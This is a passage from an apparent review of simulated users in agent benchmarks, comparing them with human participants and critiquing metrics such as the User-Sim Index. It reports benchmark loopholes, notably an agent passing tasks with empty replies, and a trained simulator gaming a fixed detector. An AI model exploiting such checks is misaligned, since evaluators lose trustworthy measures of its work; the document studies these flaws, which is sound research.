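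The choice of user model is a similar problem, since even a thousand runs with one model only measure more precisely how agents do with that model. UserSWE switches the roles of user and reviewer between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both of which are also among its 11 agents, and its intervals don't include the uncertainty from choosing that pair. Evaluators can run every agent repeatedly on the same tasks with several user models and report the results for each user model. Averaging those results into one score would hide a reversal like the one between GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3. Two or three user models also aren't a random sample of all possible users, so the spread between their results can't show how an agent would do with a new one.

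## Where simulated users differ from people

An agent's scores can be similar across several user models and still be wrong if none of those models behaves like a real customer. Two studies from early 2026 tested this on τ-bench by replacing the simulated user with people and scoring the agent in the usual way.

### Eighteen shop tasks in four countries

The January study, *Lost in Simulation*, used 18 of the 115 shop tasks. To choose them, the researchers ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They sorted the tasks into six groups by number of successes, from zero to five, and took three from each. A variant of Yusuf Rossi's exchange was in the group with four successes. About 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer, each doing four tasks with a GPT-4o agent.

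On the same 18 tasks, the agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with the US participants and 50.0% of conversations with simulated customers, a gap of about 5 points. The simulated rate is 50.0% because the selection included equal numbers of tasks with success rates of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. Across all 115 tasks, the agent's success rate with simulated customers ranged from 67.0% (Claude Sonnet 3.7) to 75.9% (Claude Sonnet 4.5). Those rates are 22 to 31 points above the rate with the US participants, but they include tasks that the participants didn't do.

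Conversations with simulated customers were about as long as those with people, but the simulated customers were more polite. They used words like "please" and "sorry" in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for people. They also asked questions roughly twice as often.

### Calibration error and regression to the mean

An average can hide errors that cancel out, so the researchers also compared success rates within each group of tasks. They adapted a measure called expected calibration error, which normally shows whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If $s_i^{\text{human}}$ and $s_i^{\text{sim}}$ are the agent's success rates with people and with simulated users in group $i$, and $w_i$ is that group's share of the human conversations, then

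$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{sim}} \right|.$$

For the US participants, this came to 15.1 percentage points. The two largest gaps were in the hardest group, where the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, and in the 60% group, where it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. The researchers conclude that simulation underestimates agents' performance on the hardest tasks and overestimates it on moderately difficult ones.

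Part of the gap on the hardest tasks is regression to the mean, which comes from how the researchers formed the groups. An agent with a 20% chance of success on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). The task then goes into the 0% group, and any new set of runs will probably do better, whoever plays the customer.

A rough calculation shows how much it could matter. Suppose the tasks' true success rates with the simulated customer are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. A task with $k$ successes in five runs then has an expected true rate of

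$$\frac{k+1}{7},$$

or 14% for a task in the hardest group and 57% for one in the 60% group. On this assumption, regression to the mean explains about 14 of the 31 points in the hardest group but only about 3 of the 21 in the 60% group.

Regression also inflates the overall calibration error. Even if people and simulated customers had the same effect on the agent, regression alone would produce an error of about 9 points, or about 11 after allowing for the small groups of only three tasks each. The measured error of 15.1 points isn't far above that. Regression would explain less of the error if many of the tasks were truly impossible or certain to succeed, since those would get the same result every time.

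The study's groups may have been unstable. When the researchers reran the 18 tasks with a simulated customer told to be less polite, 11 tasks moved to a different group. The researchers took this as evidence that the prompt matters, but if success rates were evenly spread, about 11 tasks would move by chance alone.

### A gap between dialects

The clearest result compares people with people, so it doesn't depend on the grouping. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with White participants who mostly spoke Standard American English, and in 39.4% with Black participants who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), although the second figure comes from only 22 people.

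The agent more often took the right action with the wrong details, such as a wrong item number, when talking with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.0% of conversations, compared with 25.2%). The study selected people by race and dialect together, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from the wording of their messages.

With GPT-4o as the simulated customer, the success rate was 50.0%, almost the same as with speakers of Standard American English. A company relying on this simulation would estimate the average success rate for those customers about correctly, but overestimate it by about 11 points for the others. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the success rates for India (46.2%), Kenya (43.5%) and Nigeria (43.7%) didn't differ significantly from those of the US groups.

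### 451 people and 31 simulated users

In March 2026, Zhou, Sun and colleagues reported a larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people in the United States play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks, three to a task, and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout. A language model screened the human conversations and removed those where the participant hadn't played the part properly.

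The table compares people's messages with GPT-4o's.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest trying something else | 8.4% | 19.1% |

People also gave out information more slowly. In a 50-task subset, their first two messages contained 32% of everything they wrote, compared with 43% for GPT-5-mini. In one shop task, the customer, Daiki Johnson, wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for his name and zip code, the person playing him typed just those, and answered "I am not sure" when asked which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, replied in full sentences, said without being asked that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns, while the person took eight.

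Reactions to mistakes differed too. In an airline task, the agent looked up the wrong booking, and the participant answered "No" and then "Wrong reservation", twice. In the same task, GPT-4o apologised, asked for help finding the right trip, and told the agent to add three bags to a booking the agent had just said was for a different route. These are selected examples, and the percentages for changes of strategy and for angry language come from matching words anywhere in the conversation, so they don't show how customers respond to a particular error.

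The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often when most of the general-purpose models played the user, up to 77.8% of the time, and Zhou and colleagues describe these models as an "easy mode". It succeeded less often than with people when the user was played by any of four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or to sound human. Zhou and colleagues attribute these lower rates to the models' difficulty in following a complicated role, not to greater realism.

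### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine the differences into a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index (USI). Four parts describe behaviour: communication style ($D_1$), the pattern of giving information ($D_2$), clarification ($D_3$) and reaction to errors ($D_4$). Each is an average over several measures. If a measure has the value $M$ for the model and $H$ for people, its score is

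$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H},$$

which is 100 when the two are equal. GPT-4o's 49.0% for politeness against people's 15.3% gives about 48, and its 1.0% for very short messages against 29.0% gives about 7.

The fifth part is calibration error, here as a fraction between 0 and 1. Zhou and colleagues grouped tasks by the agent's average success with all the simulated users, so regression to the mean matters much less than in the January study. The sixth, $E$, measures how closely the model's ratings of the agent match people's. After each conversation, participants answered a survey about whether the agent had done the task, how efficient and human it seemed, and whether they would use it again. $E$ is 100 minus the average difference between the model's answers and theirs, as a percentage of the scale. The index is the average of all six:

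$$\text{USI} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1-\text{ECE}) + E}{6}.$$

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the 31. The last column compares the three groups of participants with one another.

| Part | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Between groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information pattern | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
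| Calibration, 100(1 − ECE) | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings of the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| **User-Sim Index** | **76.0** | **92.7** |

Communication style accounts for over 40% of the 16.7-point shortfall, and ratings account for almost a quarter. Calibration, the only part that concerns whether the agent succeeds, accounts for about 4%. Much of the index may therefore matter little to someone who uses simulated users only to estimate a success rate.

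A model can do well on calibration error and poorly on the index, or the reverse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a calibration error of 0.081, the same as between groups of people, but its index of 60.3 was the fourth lowest. GPT-5.1 had one of the highest indices, 73.5, but a calibration error of 0.172. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the parts separately for this reason. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tests whether measures of this kind detect simulated users with deliberately introduced faults.

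### Telling the model to act like a person

To make a simulated user less polite and less forthcoming, Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt for GPT-5-mini based on their findings. They instructed the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors.

| Measure, on the same 50 tasks | People | Usual prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
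| Polite messages | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Words in the first two messages | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Messages with a long dash | 1.7% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Messages showing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibration error | | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The first two measures improved, but the model then expressed more uncertainty than people do, and it showed less emotion even though the prompt asked for more emotion. Overall, it became less like people. This was one prompt for one model on 50 tasks, so a better prompt might work, but each instruction evidently changes more than the behaviour it mentions.

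The January researchers also had mixed results. Asking the simulated customer to be less polite reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but raised it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving it a typical name and a home city reduced the error by 7.9 points for India but raised it by 8.6 for Kenya. The researchers regrouped the tasks after each change, so chance may explain much of these shifts.

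### Does simulation flatter agents?

Zhou and colleagues found that simulation overstates agent performance with most general-purpose models. The January study found that simulation understates performance on the hardest tasks and overstates it on moderately difficult ones.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. In both, the agent did better on average with a typical simulated customer than with people, by about 5 percentage points in January and by up to 14 in March. The 14-point difference comes from whichever of the 31 models inflated the agent's success rate most. GPT-4o had a calibration error of 0.096 in the March study, and calibration error can't be smaller than the difference in overall success, so GPT-4o can't have inflated the agent's success rate by more than about 10 points. That is consistent with the 5 points it showed in January.

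Regression to the mean most affects the January finding that simulation is too harsh on the hardest tasks. By the rough calculation above, 17 of the 31 points remain after correcting for it. The group has only three tasks, so a single unusual task could account for much of those 17 points.

The studies also used different agents, and the January study's instructions left out traits such as being detail-oriented. Neither study compared simulated users with people across several agents, so they can't show whether simulation ranks agents in the wrong order. Simulation could raise every agent's score by the same 10 points without changing the ranking. When Zhou and colleagues switched the agent to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the five simulated users they retested kept roughly the same order on the index, but no people talked to that agent.

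### What τ-bench's reward misses

All these success rates come from τ-bench's automatic check of the final database and the agent's messages. Zhou and colleagues also asked their participants whether the agent had done the task. Participants judged 70.6% of the runs that failed the check successful, and 33% of the runs that passed it unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall quality were nearly the same for passed and failed runs.

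Zhou and colleagues conclude that the reward is largely unrelated to quality as users see it. But users can misjudge an agent, because they see neither the database nor the shop's policy. A customer who talks the agent into a forbidden refund, for example, will be pleased with it. Users and the reward may also agree more than they appear to. τ-bench passed 81% of the runs in which participants said that a policy had prevented the task and that the agent had explained this clearly, and a correct refusal should pass.

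But the check can pass an agent that does nothing. Some airline tasks ask for something the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the database should end unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned only empty replies. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent running on GPT-4o (35%). It passed 6% of the shop tasks, few of which should end with an unchanged database.

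The newer τ²-bench checks the database, the agent's messages and its actions separately, and each task specifies which of these checks count. Even so, *Veritas* (2026), a study of automatic checks for agents, found 23 τ²-bench tasks on which an agent that does nothing gets full marks.

Other tasks are invalid because even a perfect agent fails them. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, repaired such tasks, and strong models then scored substantially higher on them. It also changed the scoring to count empty and malformed replies as failures, which substantially lowered the scores of small models such as Qwen3.5-4B.

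People and simulated users did the same tasks, so these faults affect both. They probably make the gap look smaller, because people and simulated users are unlikely to produce different results on a task that an agent can pass by doing nothing, or that no agent can pass.

### Playing a customer and being one

The participants in both studies were playing assigned roles. Someone returning her own kettle knows which kettle she means, but a participant working from a page of instructions can misread them or skip a request, and τ-bench then marks the agent as having failed the task.

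This evidently happened often. The January researchers read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers and decided who was to blame.

| Source of the failure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

Real customers also misunderstand things and give wrong details, so some of these failures would occur in a real shop. Others must come from people acting out a role. Part of the gap between people and simulated users may therefore exist because models follow an assigned role more accurately than people do, not because people are harder to serve. Zhou and colleagues' screening should have reduced this problem, though their screening model agreed with a human reviewer on only 43 of 51 conversations.

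Acting can also make people easier to deal with, because a participant who loses nothing if the refund fails has less reason to get angry or argue. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), which compares simulated customers with real purchase outcomes, points out that a τ-bench customer can't decide against the goal, because the instruction fixes it. The people in these two studies had the same fixed goals, so neither study could measure how often a real customer would have given up.

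### Medical advice from a chatbot

Simulated users can differ much more from people when the user has to make the final decision. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 members of the British public one of ten medical scenarios. Participants had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would.

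When the models received the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. People often left out symptoms, and they didn't always take up a correct suggestion.

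The researchers then had a language model play the participant. These simulated participants named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, reproducing a little over half of the drop from 94.9%. Simulation gave a better estimate than testing the model alone, but it still greatly overestimated how well people did. The chatbots had no tools and the participants weren't ill, so the size of the gap may be different for agents or real patients.

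### Models trained to imitate users

Most simulated users are assistants playing a part, and their developers trained them to be clear, helpful and thorough. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained models on the other side of the conversation. They took 343,951 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o summarise what each user wanted. The model then learned to predict the user's messages from that summary $c$ and the conversation so far:

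$$P(u_t \mid c, u_1, a_1, \ldots, u_{t-1}, a_{t-1}),$$

where $u$ stands for the user's messages and $a$ for the assistant's. It also learned to produce a special marker where the real user had stopped writing. Training worked better when it began with a model that hadn't yet been made into an assistant.

The resulting simulated user, UserLM-8B, sounded much more like a person than GPT-4o did. An AI-text detector rated its opening messages 80% human-like on average, compared with 90% for real users and 3% for GPT-4o. UserLM-8B also kept to the user's role better. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question and the assistant replied that it didn't know. UserLM-8B avoided answering its own question 94% of the time, compared with 39% for GPT-4o.

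Naous and colleagues had simulated users bring 65 short programming and arithmetic problems to a GPT-4o assistant. The assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. They regard the lower figure as more realistic, but no people did these tasks, so nobody knows which figure is closer to the score with real users. UserLM-8B also added demands that weren't in the original problem, such as a name for the function or a ban on certain built-in commands, far more often than GPT-4o did (43.8% against 1.1%). Real users do make unexpected demands, but the check was written for the original problem, so meeting these demands could lower the assistant's score.

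UserLM-8B was less successful as a τ-bench customer, with a User-Sim Index of 62.0. It sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. It also put an average of 4.8 order numbers, email addresses and similar details in each message, compared with 2.6 for people.

In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this tendency to wander from the task. Their simulator, UserLM-2.0, starts from the same kind of training and then learns by trial and error. It earns a reward for conveying what the user wants, stopping at the right time, and writing messages that a second model mistakes for real ones. The researchers retrain the second model every 25 steps. When they left it unchanged, the simulated user settled on a narrow range of message lengths that fooled no one except that model.

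In one study, a simulated conversation counts as valid if it conveys at least 80% of the user's aims, ends properly, passes some basic checks and is classified as human by at least one of three detectors.

| User | Valid conversations | Average share of aims conveyed | Fools at least one detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.7% | 79.7% | 10.2% |
| UserLM-8B | 13.0% | 64.2% | 50.2% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 46.2% | 88.0% | 71.8% |
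| Real users | 80.2% | 96.0% | 100% |

Fooling one of three detectors is a lenient standard. Gul and colleagues trained the strictest detector separately for each simulated user, and UserLM-2.0's messages scored 9.4 out of 100 for realism on that detector, compared with 96.4 for real messages. UserLM-2.0 also does much worse on complicated requests. When it had seven separate aims to convey, 12.6% of its conversations were valid, compared with 82% of real ones. Its training data came only from chats without tools, so the data included no examples of users checking an agent's work.

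*MIMESIS* reports better results on τ-bench with simulated users trained partly on people's own explanations of why they had sent each message. With a GPT-5.5 agent, these and other purpose-built simulated users gave success rates within 10.3 points of the 63.6% reported for human users, while three leading general-purpose models gave 82.4% to 84.4%. The human figure presumably comes from Zhou and colleagues, who measured the same 63.6% with GPT-5.2 as the agent. GPT-5.5 may well do better with people than GPT-5.2 did. In that case, the general-purpose models overstate its success rate by less than this comparison suggests, and some of the purpose-built simulated users may understate it.

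## How simulated users are themselves tested

Testers can now choose from many simulated users, but the measures described so far give different results for which is best. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, did well on calibration error but poorly on the User-Sim Index. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, from November 2026, separates three things a simulated user should do and tests how well existing measures check them.

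### Three demands

Tests with simulated users should produce the same ranking of agents as tests with real users, since choosing between agents is a common reason for running them. As a group, simulated users should make similar requests and complaints to those of real users and stop at similar points. Each one should keep to the goal, constraints and character of the individual it represents.

A simulation can meet one of these demands and fail another. A simulated user who complains twice as much as people do about every agent will still rank the agents correctly. If two simulated users swap goals, the group's averages stay the same, but both users now have the wrong goal. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* that most existing methods assess only individual dialogues. These methods can't detect that a group is unrealistic when each user is believable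 but none ever gets annoyed.

The November study gives examples from replays of real sessions in which people worked with agents to make things like web apps, games and logos. One user wanted a package for a YouTube channel, including a logo and a banner. Two agents attempted this with the same simulated user, and the image generator failed for both. One agent drew the images with code and delivered the files. The other delivered only text prompts for the user to paste into a different image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect". Either conversation might pass as real, but the simulated user's reactions don't show which agent made the images.

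In another session, a gamer with no coding background wanted a program that draws a crosshair on the screen. The real user complained that its colour wasn't updating. The simulated user, given the same task, told the agent which function calls to fix and in which file. GPT-5.6 Terra, the model playing this user, put code in its messages 3.46 times as often as real users did, so an agent tested with it gets help that most people couldn't give.

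A third user repeatedly asked for a payment card design in 8K resolution. The simulated user noticed that the agent's image was only 1920 by 1080 pixels, but said it wouldn't insist on 8K and approved the image.

### What earlier tests measure

*SAGE* (Shea, Lu et al., 2025) judges simulated customers by the variety of their vocabulary, human ratings of their messages, and how many different agent errors they expose. The customers are given information about the company's products and its published answers to common questions. They also have a profile based on the customers the company most wants, with details such as budget and authority to buy.

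The paper reports that SAGE finds 25% to 33% more errors than existing methods, but the comparison is with SAGE itself without the profile of the ideal customer. Averaged over five runs, the full version found 38.6 errors in a sales agent and 18.0 in a shopping agent, while the version without the profile found 29.0 and 14.4. These figures show what the profile adds, but are little evidence of how SAGE compares with other researchers' simulated users. Removing the company's information instead of the profile cut the averages to 13.6 and 13.0.

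A language model compiles the lists of errors. When Shea and colleagues compared its lists with those of three human experts, its precision was 0.73, so about a quarter of the errors it listed were not on the experts' lists. Conversations with real people exposed 14.0 errors in the sales agent, about a third as many as SAGE did. SAGE is evidently good at finding bugs, but its simulated customers seem to probe the agent in ways that people seldom do, so a company couldn't use them to estimate how often real customers will run into an error.

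Lu, Shea and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, extend this work with a simulated user that can click through a website as well as chat. Their measures cover cost, the number of agent failures found, how widely the user exercises the agent's tools, and how realistic the user is. For example, if $q_i$ is the share of the agent's tool calls that go to tool $i$, and there are $N$ tools, one measure of coverage is

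$$\frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i \log_2 q_i}{\log_2 N},$$

which is 0 if the agent only ever uses one tool and 1 if it uses all of them equally. High coverage is useful for finding bugs, but it can conflict with realism. If most real customers just want to know where their parcel is, a realistic group will have low coverage.

To score realism, a language model checks whether each message is consistent with the simulated user's profile, goal and background knowledge. A simulated user that faithfully follows an unrealistic profile therefore gets a perfect realism score. Lu and colleagues reply that their profiles come from real conversations or domain experts, but this helps only to the extent that the profiles are accurate.

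In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues compare simulated users with people more directly, using 909 annotated conversations between people and language models. Their measures include how similar the writing and interaction styles are, ratings of the assistant's work, and whether a judge can tell that the user is artificial.

### Ten deliberate faults

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* tested whether such measures work by damaging a simulated user on purpose and checking whether its scores fell. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first read each real session and wrote a profile of the user's goal, constraints, preferences, manner and conditions for stopping. GPT-5.6 Terra then played that user with a new agent. It began with the real user's opening message and files, and it could see the text files the agent produced.

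The researchers then introduced one fault into the simulated user and reran the session with the same agent. They took some faults from earlier papers and others from their own reading of real and simulated sessions. The table shows which of three earlier sets of measures detected each fault.

| Fault | What the damaged user does | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouritism | Excuses one agent's mistakes and praises its work | No | No | No |
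| Grudge | Stays as dissatisfied as the real user was with the original agent, however good the new one is | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approval of broken work | Accepts faulty work and asks for the next thing | Yes | No | No |
| Early stop | Leaves after about half as many messages as the real user | No | No | Yes |
| Front-loading | States every requirement in the first two messages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
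| Wrong goal | Steers towards a different product, such as a case analysis instead of a court petition | No | Yes | No |
| No constraints | Forgets all requirements except those in the opening message | No | No | Yes |
| Wrong manner | Writes in a contrasting style, such as formal instead of terse | Yes | No | Yes |
| Debugging | Diagnoses problems and proposes fixes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong language | Switches language after the opening message | Yes | Yes | No |

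Of the ten faults, SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six, VISTA detected five, and the User-Sim Index detected none. The researchers' own new measures detected all ten.

### The paired comparison

The sessions vary a great deal. In the easier set, users sent a median of 7 messages, and in the harder set 26. The researchers therefore compare each damaged run with the undamaged run of the same session and agent. If $s(x)$ is a measure's score for a run $x$, the drop for pair $i$ is

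$$d_i = s(x_i^{\text{undamaged}}) - s(x_i^{\text{damaged}}).$$

A measure detects a fault if the 95% interval around the average drop lies entirely above zero. For example, when the simulated user forgot its constraints, the score on the researchers' constraint check fell by an average of 0.064 (95% interval 0.032 to 0.097), so the check detected the fault.

For measures that apply only to a group of sessions, the researchers draw 100 sessions at random, compare the damaged and undamaged groups, and repeat this 200 times. To count as a detection, the score has to drop in about 97.5% of the draws. A set of measures gets credit for detecting a fault if any of its measures detects it by either method.

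This rule put the User-Sim Index at a disadvantage because its behavioural part describes a group, so it could take only the group test. That test is stricter than the one on individual pairs because it uses fewer sessions at a time. For example, when the simulated user approved broken work, SimulatorArena's rating of writing style fell by about the same amount in both tests but passed only the one on individual pairs. The User-Sim Index fell in 91% of draws when the user had the wrong manner and in 86% when it debugged for the agent, so it responded to these faults, but not consistently enough to pass.

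The study gives full group results for eight of the ten faults. On the group test alone, SimulatorArena detected four of the eight, VISTA three, SWE-Together two, and the researchers' full set of measures all eight. But the researchers' four measures of group behaviour, the closest equivalent to the User-Sim Index, detected only two. They detected the other six by averaging their judge's scores for individual conversations.

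### A suite built for these faults

The researchers' own suite tests each of the three requirements separately. For ranking, a language model labels the user's reactions, and the suite orders the agents by average satisfaction score. For group behaviour, the suite compares simulated and real users on the kinds of message they send, the length and style of those messages, their reactions after an agent's error, and how much of the information in a conversation comes from the user. For individuals, a judge checks whether the simulated user's goal, constraints and persona match the real session.

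The researchers developed this suite in response to gaps in the earlier ones, then tested it on the same faults. Several of its measures match a fault almost exactly. For example, one measure checks constraints, and one of the faulty users forgets them. Detecting 10 out of 10 faults therefore mainly shows that the suite catches the faults it was designed to catch. A harder test would use faults chosen by people who hadn't seen the suite. The ten don't include, for example, UserLM-8B's tendency to add new demands to the original task.

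The suite also has eight main measures to VISTA's three, so it is more likely to pass by luck. If a fault had no effect and the measures were independent, at least one measure would still pass about 18% of the time for the suite and about 7% for VISTA. This probably explains little of the result, because most of the suite's drops are far from zero.

Detecting favouritism is the least secure of the suite's successes. The researchers measure agreement between two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, the number of pairs of agents ranked in the same order minus the number ranked in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Favouritism lowered the suite's $\tau$ by 0.04 (interval 0.02 to 0.08). It lowered the $\tau$ based on SimulatorArena's assistant ratings by 0.03, but that interval just reached zero, so the result counts as a miss. The study's later comparison used nine agents. With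 that many, reversing the order of one pair changes $\tau$ by 0.056, so both drops are smaller than one reversal on average.

Detecting a fault on average is also much easier than recognising a damaged user in a single conversation. Even the suite's best measure for each fault scored the undamaged run higher in only 53% to 75% of pairs. The persona check was the best at sorting a mixed collection of runs with faults in individual behaviour, but with a pass mark that let through 5% of the damaged runs, it let through only 10% of the undamaged ones.

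Human raters did no better, correctly picking the damaged run from a pair 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Even when the user had switched languages, which should be obvious, they were right only 68% of the time, and two raters gave the same answer for only 10% of those pairs. The raters may not have understood the task, so their results are weak evidence about how subtle the faults are.

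The differences were also small because the undamaged simulated user already had many of the same faults. The helpful gamer, for example, came from a run with that user. Telling a simulated user to debug for the agent has less effect if it already does so.

### Did the user abandon its goal?

The researchers' language-model judge sometimes makes debatable decisions about individual users. One real user wanted to start a YouTube channel with free AI tools, on a popular topic that few channels covered. The user rejected the agent's first idea but liked the suggestion of alternate history. The simulated user, talking to a new agent, chose internet mysteries instead. This conversation received full marks for keeping to the goal under VISTA and SWE-Together, but the researchers' judge recorded a major change.

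The researchers present this as a failure of the earlier measures. But the real user seems to have picked the topic from one agent's suggestions, and another agent may well have suggested different ones. Penalising the simulated user for choosing a different channel partly requires it to repeat the real user's choices, as a fixed script would.

The profiles can cause the same problem. In a session about a voice assistant, the original agent proposed two speech models, and the profile listed them as the user's requirements. A simulated user with this profile might reject equally good models proposed by a new agent.

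### Scores that favour approving broken work

The researchers also combined each earlier set's measures into a single score. On these scores, the user who approved broken work usually beat the undamaged user, who came out ahead in only 34% of pairs with SimulatorArena, 37% with VISTA and 29% with SWE-Together. When all 100 users in a group approved broken work, all three scores ranked that group above an undamaged one almost every time. Selecting simulated conversations for training by such a score would therefore favor those in which the user approved broken work.

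Part of this comes from how the researchers adapted the measures. SWE-Together counts the user's corrections to judge the agent. The experiment instead treats fewer corrections as a sign of a better simulated user, which SWE-Together's designers never proposed, and the approving user made about seven fewer per conversation.

The three VISTA measures in the experiment all concern the simulated user's consistency with its profile, knowledge and goal, yet all three rose when the user approved broken work. This is presumably because a user who says "great, now do the next part" says little that the judge could mark down.

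The researchers' own measures of group behaviour have a similar weakness. One of them compares how often simulated and real users take each kind of action, such as reporting a bug or telling the agent to proceed. If action $a$ makes up $p_a$ percent of simulated users' messages and $r_a$ percent of real users' messages, the score is

$$\sum_a \min(p_a, r_a).$$

Suppose that 60% of real users' messages are complaints and 40% are approvals, while simulated users' messages are 80% complaints and 20% approvals. The score adds the smaller percentage for each type of message, giving $60 + 20 = 80$. If a quarter of the simulated users are replaced with ones who approve everything, and all users send the same number of messages, complaints fall to 60%, approvals rise to 40%, and the score is 100. If all the simulated users approve everything, the score is 40.

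These numbers are invented, but the experiment shows the same pattern. On this measure, a group in which a quarter of the users approved broken work scored higher than an undamaged group 86% of the time, but a group in which all of them did so always scored lower. Stopping early also raised the score, by 18 points on average, because undamaged simulated users continued longer than real ones. The suite detected early stopping only through its checks on individual users' goals, constraints and personas.

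### No simulated user led on all three demands

The researchers then used their suite to test six simulated users by replaying 351 real sessions in 23 languages. Each score runs from 0 to 100, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the other three.

| Simulated user | Ranking agents | Group behaviour | Individual behaviour | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' method, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | **87** | 83 | **70** |
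| SimulatorArena's method, GPT-5-mini | **57** | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Researchers' method, Terra | 42 | 73 | **84** | 64 |
| Researchers' method, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench's method, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

SimulatorArena's method ranked agents most accurately, although it came fourth on group behaviour and tied for fourth on individual behaviour. Its $\tau$ was 0.67, compared with 0.44 for Sonnet 5. Nine agents make 36 pairs, of which SimulatorArena's method ordered about 30 correctly and Sonnet 5 about 26. That difference could easily be due to chance, and so could the one-point gap in the overall scores.

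The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the model, because SimulatorArena's method ran on GPT-5-mini and τ²-bench's on the older GPT-4.1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the profiles and labelled the users' reactions, which may have helped Sonnet 5, a later model from the same family. MIMESIS-9B saw only the agent's messages and a goal taken from the profile, so it couldn't inspect the agent's work.

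The "right order" is itself uncertain. It comes from about 1,000 other real sessions per agent, in which Sonnet 4.6 labelled how users reacted. An agent's satisfaction score is

$$\frac{N_{\text{accept}} + N_{\text{stop}} - N_{\text{correct}} - N_{\text{reject}}}{N_{\text{all}}},$$

where $N_{\text{all}}$ counts all labelled reactions, including neutral ones, plus the stops. The same model labels the simulated users' reactions, so if it habitually mistakes polite complaints for acceptance, it can make the same mistake on both sides and inflate the agreement. The formula also counts the end of a session in the agent's favour, even if the user gave up in disgust. The researchers allow for other reference rankings, including ones based on people's direct comparisons of agents. Such a ranking would avoid both problems, though people can misjudge an agent's work too, as the participants in the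 τ-bench study sometimes did.

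## When fixed prompts are the better test

Checking a simulated user requires real sessions to compare it with and a judge to make the comparison, and the judge can be wrong too. A static test (a single prompt, a fixed script or a recorded history) needs no such check. It also costs less to run, and if the agent fails, a second model can't have caused the failure.

### What a run costs

SWE-INTERACT tested agents on the same 75 coding tasks both with a single prompt and with a simulated user, so the results can be compared directly. Each cell gives the single-prompt figure first.

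| Agent | Steps per run | Tokens per run, excluding cached ones | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 109 → 425 | 0.14M → 0.36M | $2.78 → $9.84 |
| Opus 4.8 | 56 → 181 | 0.17M → 0.35M | $5.09 → $11.80 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72 → 217 | 0.55M → 1.53M | $2.55 → $7.40 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 54 → 175 | 0.15M → 0.24M | $2.96 → $6.10 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 86 → 144 | 1.19M → 5.37M | Not given |

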